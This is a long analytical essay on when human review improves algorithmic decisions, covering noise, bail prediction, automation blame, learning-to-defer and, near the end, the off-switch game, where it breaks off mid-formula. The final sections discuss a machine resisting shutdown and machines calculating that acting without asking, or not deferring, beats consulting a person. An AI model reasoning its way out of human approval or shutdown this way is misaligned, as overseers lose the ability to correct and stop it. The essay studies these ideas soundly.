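In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise". An earlier article with the same title (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) opens with a customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the two offices returned very different quotes.

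To measure noise, an organisation can give the same files to several employees who work independently. Two of the book's authors helped an insurance company do this. The median difference between two underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, and between two claims adjusters valuing the same claim it was 43%. If two underwriters' prices average $10,000, a 55% difference means one quotes $7,250 and the other $12,750. Managers seldom suspect gaps this large. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median guess among 828 senior executives in various industries was 10%.

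One might hope that high and low prices cancel out. They do not, because the insurer loses the overcharged customer and loses money on the undercharged one. The usual way to express this is to square the errors, so that large ones count for more. Write each error as b + n, where b is the average error, called bias, and n is the noise in that particular judgement, which averages zero. When we square b + n and take the average, the cross term disappears and leaves

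average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where "noise" now means the standard deviation of n. Suppose a team of underwriters is right on average, with a noise of $2,000. A formula that overprices every policy by $1,500 has a smaller squared error than the team, although the formula is always wrong and the team is right on average. With a bias of $2,500, the formula would be worse.

Consistency is an advantage only while the error common to all decisions stays small. A biased formula also disadvantages the same kinds of people every time, and consistency does not make up for treating them badly. Not every automated system is consistent, either. A language model can give different answers for the same file, so an insurer that replaced its underwriters with one would have to measure the noise again.

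Differences between cases cannot explain the variation in the insurance figures, because everyone had the same file. Critics of human review mainly conclude that giving people discretion brings this noise back. If each underwriter may adjust the formula's price, two customers with identical files can again receive different quotes.

### The New York bail study

Courts have the same problem. The economist Mullainathan describes a justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge is inconsistent from day to day. In 2018, he and other economists and computer scientists, led by Jon Kleinberg, published the best-known estimate of the harm done by human discretion. They used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail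 or at home. The team trained an algorithm on past cases to predict who would break the conditions of release, which mostly meant failing to appear in court.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The team got around this by using the differences between judges. Courts assigned cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, for illustration, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 people. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court. The algorithm then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 50 of those 100 missed court, 85 no-shows remain among the 800 still released. The algorithm has jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 25 fewer no-shows. Every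 outcome in this comparison is known because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm assessed.

The main estimates required further assumptions, since the algorithm would also release some people whom judges had jailed. In the simulations, it cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates rather than offenses such as robbery.

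Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that judges in the study often released high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest defendants. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The model had learned their general policy without their case-by-case departures from it, which suggests that many of those departures were noise.

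### Objections to the bail study

Selective labels remain a problem for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Suppose a judge jails a defendant who threatened a witness in the courtroom, and the data don't include the threat. An algorithm that predicts his behavior from that of released defendants with the same record will underestimate the danger of releasing him. Kleinberg's team dealt with this by testing a range of assumptions about how much riskier such defendants might be.

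Judges may also care about things that the algorithm does not predict, which economists call omitted payoffs. A judge might worry more about violence than missed hearings, or hesitate to jail someone who would lose a job. Her decision would then look like a bad prediction when it was a reasonable choice with another aim. This objection is weaker in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. The simulated gains also held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and came with smaller racial disparities. To justify the difference, a judge would therefore need an aim that the team did not check.

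Later research partly supports the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether replacing all of their decisions was an improvement depended on how one weighs crime against jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the nine-factor pretrial tool described earlier and found that it misclassified more defendants than judges working alone, and was needlessly harsh. Kleinberg's result concerns one carefully built model for one city, and does not show that the tools courts use are better than judges.

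The gap between people and algorithms is also smaller in some experiments. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool consulted for more than a million American defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment behind this kind of claim and again found that people and the algorithm did about equally well. But algorithms outperformed people on three other datasets. They also did better when people had more facts about each defendant, and the gap was especially large when participants did not learn immediately whether each answer was right.

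Real judges get worse feedback than those participants did. They may learn about a bad release months later, and they never learn about an unnecessary detention, because a jailed defendant has no chance to show that he would have returned to court. Without those outcomes, it is hard for judges to improve and for others to evaluate them.

### When waiting is the error

A reviewer can also do harm by taking time, even without changing any outputs. Suppose a system chooses the right action in 95 of 100 emergencies, but waiting for approval makes the action too late in 10 of the 100. Even a reviewer who corrected all five errors and made none could then succeed in only 90. Automatic emergency brakes don't wait for the driver's approval because a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second.

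OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used missile defence to make the same point in remarks reported by Axios. He said he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or against using it to intercept incoming missiles, which requires a very fast response. He described a harder case between the two, in which an aircraft seems about to bomb South Korea and there is no time to consult a person. That case raises the question of how certain the system would have to be.

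Whether a system should act without human approval depends on what happens if it waits and what happens if it acts by mistake. Intercepting an unmanned missile by mistake wastes an interceptor, but shooting down an aircraft by mistake kills the people in it. Petrov's case was at the other extreme, since passing on a false alarm as real might have led to an irreversible attack. Speed is a strong argument against requiring human approval when inaction would do serious harm and a mistaken action would do little. When both would do serious harm, delay is a drawback of human approval but doesn't settle whether to require it.

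### Chess and the expiring human contribution

Some critics accept that people add value to today's systems but expect that value to disappear as the systems improve. Their favourite example is chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov helped launch a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

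In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and chess programs. Teams of people and programs outperformed even the strongest programs playing alone. Two American amateurs running three computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they chose which positions the programs should examine more deeply and how well they handled conflicting advice.

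This history counts against a simple version of the critics' argument. Eight years after a machine had beaten the best human player, people could still improve a machine's play by working with it, because the engines had weaknesses that people could recognise, such as poor long-term planning.

Engines have since become far stronger. The best now have ratings of around 3,600, based on games against other engines, while the highest human rating ever is 2,882. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player who is d points weaker can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. With a gap of 700 points, that is less than 0.02 points per game. This figure is only a rough guide because the two kinds of rating come from separate pools of players, but it suggests that a person who rejects an engine's move will rarely have found a better one. Players can still construct a few unusual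 positions that engines misjudge, but a reviewer would have to recognise them during a game.

It is harder to establish whether a person still adds anything. Freestyle tournaments faded during the 2010s, and no large one seems to have been held with current engines. The closest substitute is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. The great majority of games at the highest level now end in draws, perhaps because the engines leave no mistakes for people to correct. But perfect play by both sides probably also leads to a draw, so these results cannot reveal a small human contribution to choosing openings or directing the analysis. There is little sign that a person approving each move now improves on a top engine, and under time pressure a person who overrules it is likely to choose a worse move.

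Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine. The board shows everything relevant, so a human player has no private information, whereas a judge may have some about a defendant. The rules never change, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Engines can play millions of practice games and learn the result of each. In bail decisions, some facts never reach the data, many outcomes remain unknown, and people disagree about how much jailing a given gain in safety justifies. We should therefore expect humans to stop adding value first in tasks with complete records and quick, undisputed results. Better prediction can reduce the value they add in other tasks too, but it cannot supply missing facts or settle disputes about aims.

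### What critics would leave to people

Few critics want to remove people from the whole process. The old prediction rules depended on human judgment. Burgess relied on expert opinion to decide which factors were favourable, and the electroshock scale used psychiatrists' impressions of each patient, some of them quite vague. The clinicians were useful observers, even though a rule combined their observations better than they did. A modern version might have a nurse record how a patient looks and a model estimate the risk.

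People would also choose the objective. A city could use Kleinberg's algorithm to reduce crime or to reduce the number of people in jail, and even perfect predictions can't determine which it should prefer or how risky a defendant must be to stay in jail. Critics would have a legislature or a court settle these questions once, in public, rather than leave them to each judge in every case.

Finally, people would audit the results and change or withdraw a system that performs badly. Critics can argue that this deserves more effort than approving individual decisions, because a bad system can escape criticism when the public wrongly trusts an ineffective reviewer. But audits require evidence that full automation can remove. If an algorithm made every bail decision in New York, auditors could no longer compare lenient judges with strict ones. They would need another way to find out whether the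 algorithm jailed people unnecessarily, such as releasing a random sample of borderline defendants and seeing who returned to court.

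## The view that the human is there to take the blame

If reviewers often make a good system worse, it is odd that so many organisations pay for them. Some may be following the law or the custom in their industry. A more cynical explanation is that a reviewer is useful after something goes wrong, because the organisation has a record of which employee approved the decision and can blame that person.

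A reviewer may be blamed without anyone having planned it, because the reviewer was the last person to handle the case, or a company may have put the reviewer there to take the blame. It is much easier to document that a reviewer was blamed than that a company intended it, since few companies would record such a plan. Matthias's responsibility gap was the worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a machine did. The worry here is that the public and the courts will blame somebody anyway, and will pick the wrong person or only one of several who deserve it.

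### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology. Elish allows that this may happen by accident or by intention.

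One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. With no direct reading of the water level, the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

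The operators did make the accident worse. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident, and within two weeks of the accident a front-page headline blamed human error. But as Elish points out, "human error" in such accounts generally means error by operators. Other people had designed a control room that did not show the water level, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe. In the break-even rule, shutting off the pumps counts as a wrong override. That mistake is at least as good a reason to give operators a working gauge as it is to lock them out, which is how a critic of human involvement could use it.

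Official rules can direct blame towards the operator before any accident happens. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even if software flies it for most of the trip. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to pilots who did not understand what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. As Elish observes, certification covered the autopilot as software but not the handover between software and crew, so by that standard only the crew could have failed.

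Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians rapidly typed a wrong series of commands, while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and a newspaper headline blamed the computer. Elish offers two explanations. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and the technicians could have learned that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. This suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident becomes public immediately and they had some chance of preventing it. A human in the loop always has that chance in theory, because nothing takes effect until they act.

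### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, so she was "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was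 crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case the alarm was false, and not to warn the driver that it was waiting. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, but the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records did not support this. Elish's definition therefore fits her less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island, who were watching their instruments and were misled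 by them.

But Uber relied mainly on the driver's attention in an emergency and had removed much of what could have made up for a lapse. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled during self-driving to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that a standard Volvo would have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made this change less than five months before the crash, and that its competitor Cruise used two employees per car. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

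Managers also knew that drivers used their phones. In the eleven months to February 2018 they caught 18 drivers doing so, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Cameras filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. The agency named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

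Prosecutors concentrated on one of these causes. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but nobody who had designed or approved the testing programme faced charges.

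Vasquez deserved some of the blame. The case supports the crumple-zone view because she alone faced criminal charges for a risk that several people had created. It is much weaker evidence that Uber employed safety drivers in order to blame them. Uber needed them because its software was unfinished. If it had only wanted someone to blame, it could have skipped their training, which lasted at least three weeks and included practice with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalkers.

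### How observers divide the blame

Because of Vasquez's phone, it is hard to tell how people would have judged a driver who made a more forgivable mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied this with hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

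People in this experiment were willing to blame a machine, but less willing when a human had also failed. That is the normal situation when a system with a human in the loop causes harm, because any harmful output that takes effect has also got past a reviewer. Adding a reviewer could therefore reduce the blame that falls on the system even if the reviewer never catches anything. The participants were judging short stories about cars, and jurors who spend weeks on the evidence may judge differently. Awad and colleagues nevertheless thought the pattern strong enough to recommend that legislators, rather than juries, set the safety standards for shared-control cars.

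### The reverse centaur

The writer Cory Doctorow makes the bolder claim that some employers will keep a reviewer mainly for the blame. He developed it in essays such as *Humans Are Not Perfectly Vigilant* (2024), in the lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), and in a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, which Farrar, Straus and Giroux published in June 2026. Chess players called a human working with a computer a centaur, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. In a reverse centaur the machine is the head, and a person serves as its body. Doctorow's example is a hospital that buys an AI system to read scans:

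1. The system is expensive, so the hospital buys it only if it can save more than the price in wages.
2. To save that much, it dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest check the system's output.
3. The remaining radiologists have too many scans to check them properly, and staying alert is harder because the system is usually right.
4. They still sign every diagnosis, so a missed tumour counts as their mistake.

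In the sales pitch Doctorow imagines, the hospital dismisses nine in ten of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, and pays half of that to the AI company. If it kept them all, it would be $10 million worse off. He concludes that the last radiologist's real job is to be what the writer Dan Davies calls an "accountability sink", a place where responsibility disappears.

Whether the third step follows depends on how long a proper check takes. Suppose ten radiologists each read 100 scans in an eight-hour day, which gives them just under five minutes per scan. If one of them has to check all 1,000, each scan gets less than 29 seconds. That is enough if checking takes a tenth as long as reading a scan from scratch. If checking takes half as long, the hospital can dismiss five radiologists, but any further cut would leave too little time for proper checks. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring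 Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. If so, the hospital can't save on wages and still have every scan properly checked. Some other outputs, such as a citation that a clerk can look up, are much quicker to verify.

The first step has exceptions as well. A hospital might buy the system to find more tumours, or because it cannot hire enough radiologists. Doctorow says he would welcome a tool that gave radiologists a second opinion and prompted them to look again, even if they then read 98 scans a day instead of 100. He doubts that investors have put so much money into AI to make radiology more accurate and more expensive. This is a forecast about what buyers will do, and one can test it for a given employer by comparing how many cases each reviewer handled before and after it adopted the system.

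### Doctors as guarantors

Physicians have begun to make a related complaint. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ article, argues that requiring doctors to approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such approval. The article argues that doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, and cannot be relied on to catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients.

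In the article's example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool was right.

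Suppose she is 95% sure that the nodule is harmless, and that the patient is therefore better off without a biopsy. If she overrides the tool, she has to do paperwork and takes a one in twenty chance of having dismissed a correct cancer warning. Accepting the flag carries little risk for her even when it is wrong, because a biopsy that finds nothing rarely looks like a mistake. A doctor who considered only her own exposure would accept the flag every time. The threat of blame then discourages the independent judgement she is there to provide, much as the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors did. When a tool marks a scan as clear, the same fear may lead her to order tests the patient does not need.

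The complaint that the human is there to take the blame is most convincing for unregulated medical AI, because the doctor may be the first person to check whether the tool works. Doctors already answer for how they use blood tests and scanners that they did not design, but someone else has usually established how often a blood test is wrong. Toro-Tobon notes that whether doctors can rely on such checks varies across medical AI. Regulators treat diagnostic tools in radiology as medical devices. Hospitals often develop emergency risk scores themselves, and primary care doctors use general-purpose generative AI, in both cases often without regulation.

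### Oversight as cover for bad tools

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that human oversight policies also harm the public, by helping governments adopt tools that they should reject. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in a journal in 2022, he collected 41 policy documents from around the world. They comprised 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they require:

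| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's GDPR | A token human is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive for federal agencies | People tend to use discretion in harmful ways |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

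The documents are not a random sample, and the counts describe an early stage of lawmaking because Green finished before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. His main argument, which does not depend on the counts, is that officials who trust an algorithm only on condition that people frequently override it should improve it or stop using it. Promising human oversight lets them avoid that choice, and it lets them both praise a tool and excuse it. Austria's employment service advertised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, but when the public objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

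*State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case on risk scores in sentencing, contains a similar contradiction. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it even without the score. As Green says, a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and if it does change them, the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify using it.

His clearest example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, detectives receive 24 wrong matches for every correct one. By the break-even rule, almost any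 reviewer would improve on such a system, but the rule doesn't address whether a city should have the system at all. The chief and the vendors, not the detective, had made that decision.

Wilson and colleagues call the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, and point to a legal incentive for it. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company would have had a reason to announce that its system had a human in the loop without explaining what that person did.

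Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting the algorithm decide alone. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be forbidden, including, in his view, facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, and an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would run these experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners before deploying the tool, and would track overrides afterwards.

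The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool and make it harder for them to blame a caseworker later. But laboratory trials are too small to reveal rare, serious failures, for the reason given earlier. A council vote could also legitimise a flawed tool more effectively than any reviewer could, because critics would have to argue against a democratic decision.

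### Closing the gap between blame and control

A person is in a moral crumple zone when their share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control. Defenders of human review can therefore answer the objection by proposing to give the reviewer more control or to move the blame elsewhere.

Uber tried the first when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited its cars to 25 mph. The NTSB considered the changes to supervision a start on fixing the faults that had contributed to the crash. It asked Arizona to require companies to plan for safety drivers' inattention, but did not recommend removing the drivers. Some of the improvement came from the machine, however. According to Fortune, Uber said its new software would have started braking for Herzberg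 more than four seconds before the original impact, so the driver would have had little to do.

A named person can be a safeguard if they have the information to recognise a failure, enough time to act, and the power to stop the system without suffering for it. It is then fair to hold them responsible for carelessness, and the prospect of blame may make them more careful. Petrov had enough independence to report a false alarm. The Dutch officials who reviewed benefit claims lacked the information to recognise a failure, so their reviews could add little safety.

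A legislature can also decide in advance to shift the blame from the human to the company. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government has yet to bring fully into force, gives the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind the car is responsible for that instead, though the person must still take over if the car gives them proper warning. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, whose car was an unfinished prototype that needed constant supervision.

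Making deployers liable would also weaken the last step of Doctorow's argument, because the hospital would pay for missed tumours whoever had signed the diagnosis. The hospital might still cut its staff, because doing so gains it $10 million a year in his example and it might expect the additional errors to cost less than that. The law should also leave reviewers some responsibility. A doctor with no liability would have less reason to accept a dubious flag, but also less reason to look at it closely.

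Finally, a badly designed role for the human reviewer does not prove that human review is useless. Green accepts that how much a better design would help is an open empirical question, and he mentions promising ideas such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He doubts that design can solve the whole problem, partly because training has reduced automation bias without eliminating it. He adds that even a perfect reviewer would not make an unjust use of an algorithm just. That is a good reason to reject some tools, but not a reason to remove the reviewer from the others.

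Aviation, one of Elish's own cases, shows that unfair blame and good results can coexist. She acknowledges that highly automated flight has become significantly safer over the decades, even though the rules still hold the pilot responsible for failures that begin elsewhere. Records can partly show whether a particular reviewer is more than a scapegoat. An employer who wants a safeguard should know how many outputs its reviewers stopped last year, and what happened to reviewers who stopped an output that turned out to be correct.

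## The view that the human is an input with a price

Before anyone reviews a case, some AI systems estimate how likely a person is to answer correctly, compare that with their own chance of being right, and pass the case to the person only if the improvement is worth the cost of the person's time. Researchers call the choice to pass on a case deferral. The people who design these systems treat a human expert as an input, like data or computing power, that is worth buying only at some prices.

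### Learning to defer

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system with two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A rejector receives the same X-ray and decides whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. Social media companies already moderate content in roughly this way, with software filtering easily recognised inappropriate posts and people screening the rest.

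Developers train both parts to minimise a single total, the system's loss. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and a right answer adds nothing, whether the classifier or the expert gives it. Asking the expert about case x also adds a charge, c(x), measured in errors. If an error costs an organisation $200 and a review costs $10, then c(x) is 0.05.

The rule for deferring follows in one step. Let m be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right in a given case, and p the probability that the expert would be right. The expected loss is 1 − m if the classifier answers and 1 − p + c(x) if the expert does. The system should therefore defer only if

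p − c(x) ≥ m.

If an expert is right 90% of the time and each consultation costs as much as 0.05 errors, asking the expert is worth 0.85 (0.90 minus 0.05). A classifier should therefore defer when it is 80% likely to be right, but answer the case itself when it is 88% likely to be right, even though the expert is more accurate. Over 100 cases of the second kind, the expert would prevent two errors but cost as much as five.

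The break-even rule applied to a reviewer who sees every case, including easy ones where the reviewer might overturn a correct answer. A system that defers can keep those easy cases from the reviewer. Suppose a classifier is right in 99% of 800 routine cases and 60% of 200 hard ones, while an expert is right in 90% of both. The classifier alone gets 912 of the 1,000 cases right and the expert alone gets 900. If the classifier takes the routine cases and the expert takes the hard ones, they get 972 right, which is synergy because together they do better than either alone. The gain over the classifier is 60 correct answers, and the expert's time is priced at the equivalent of only 10 errors. But this gain depends on the rejector identifying which cases are hard. If it sent 200 cases to the expert at random, the total would fall to about 910.

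Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should train the classifier with the expert in mind. In their example, the data come from two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and a simple classifier trained to fit both groups is likely to fit neither. Developers do better to train the classifier for the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. An organisation that later dismissed the expert to save money would have a classifier that was never trained to handle most of the cases.

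The method accounts for knowledge that the expert has and the classifier lacks, because p reflects everything the expert gets right, for whatever reason. But the rejector has only the recorded data to use in deciding when to defer. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and the classifier is right about 980 of them. A doctor who talks to the patients would correct 15 of the 20 errors but make 35 new ones. Then p is 0.96, below the classifier's 0.98, so the system never defers to the doctor, because it cannot identify the 15 patients for whom the conversation would help. Similarly, it would use the formula's prediction for Meehl's professor with the broken leg unless the data contained some sign of the fracture.

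Deferral therefore protects only weakly against failures that a system does not detect. A missile warning system that assigned its own alarm a high probability of being right would not have deferred to Petrov.

In more recent research, the expert can be a human specialist or another AI model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that choose among several experts, each of which can have its own error rate and fixed fee. Suppose a system's own model is right 80% of the time and costs nothing extra, a larger model is right 90% of the time for a fee of 0.01, and a human specialist is right 95% of the time for a fee of 0.10. If a correct answer is worth 1, their expected values after fees are 0.80, 0.89 and 0.85, so the larger model gets the case. The specialist would get it only if the specialist's fee were below 0.06.

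Even finding out how good the experts are costs money, because the usual way to train such a system is to ask every expert about every training example. DeSalvo and colleagues' method asks at most one expert per example. In their experiments, it matched the usual method's accuracy with less than 40% of the queries.

### The off-switch game

A system trained to defer follows a rule that its designers chose. A more capable machine that plans its own steps might be able to decide for itself whether people can interfere with it. Some researchers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, worry that such a machine would resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off.

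*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine's only objective is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off; or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

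Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the machine waits and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, which gives an expected value of 6. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q. They wrongly stop a share q of the good actions and wrongly allow a share q of the bad ones, so waiting is worth

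6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q.

This is more than 2 if q is below 0.4. If the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10q. Waiting is then better only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time.

| Expected value if the machine | 60% sure the action is good | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 2 | 9 |
| Asks a person who is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
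| Asks a person who is wrong 4% of the time | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Asks a person who is wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 7.5 |
| Asks a person who is wrong 50% of the time | 1 | 4.5 |

Someone who is wrong 20% of the time improves the less certain machine's decisions but makes the more certain machine's decisions worse. Asking someone who is wrong half the time never helps, because their answers are no better than a coin toss. The machine has a reason to keep its off switch only because a person's decision to press it, unlike a power cut caused by lightning, is evidence that the action is bad.

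When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting beats acting if the person is more likely to be right than the machine. This is the learning-to-defer rule for an expert who costs nothing to consult. Any cost of asking reduces the value of waiting by that amount. A machine that is 95% sure can gain at most 0.5 by asking, so if asking costs more than that, it should not consult even a person who is never wrong.

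In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a machine with no uncertainty about what a person wants never defers to someone who sometimes errs. If asking has any downside, it doesn't defer even to someone who never errs. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. The machine deferred in some cases when its learning method tracked how uncertain its estimate of those preferences was, but never when it kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would.

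The machine's choice depends on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Suppose a machine estimates that it is right 95% of the time but is right only 60% of the time. It will not consult the person who is right 80% of the time, so it will obtain 2 instead of 4.

### Unequal stakes and careless people

Most real actions don't have equal possible gains and losses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that lets the person's error rate differ for good and bad actions. Under this formula, waiting is better than acting if the harm the person prevents by stopping bad actions exceeds the benefit lost by stopping good ones. This is the same break-even inequality without the cost of review, but here the machine does the calculation.

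A person who is wrong more often than the machine can still be worth asking if they stop enough of the most harmful actions, as in the earlier example of a rare grave error. A machine that decided whether to ask by comparing only their accuracy would wrongly choose not to.

How often people err probably depends on the stakes as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly make mistakes when little depends on the choice. In their model, a person allows an action of value U with probability

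1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

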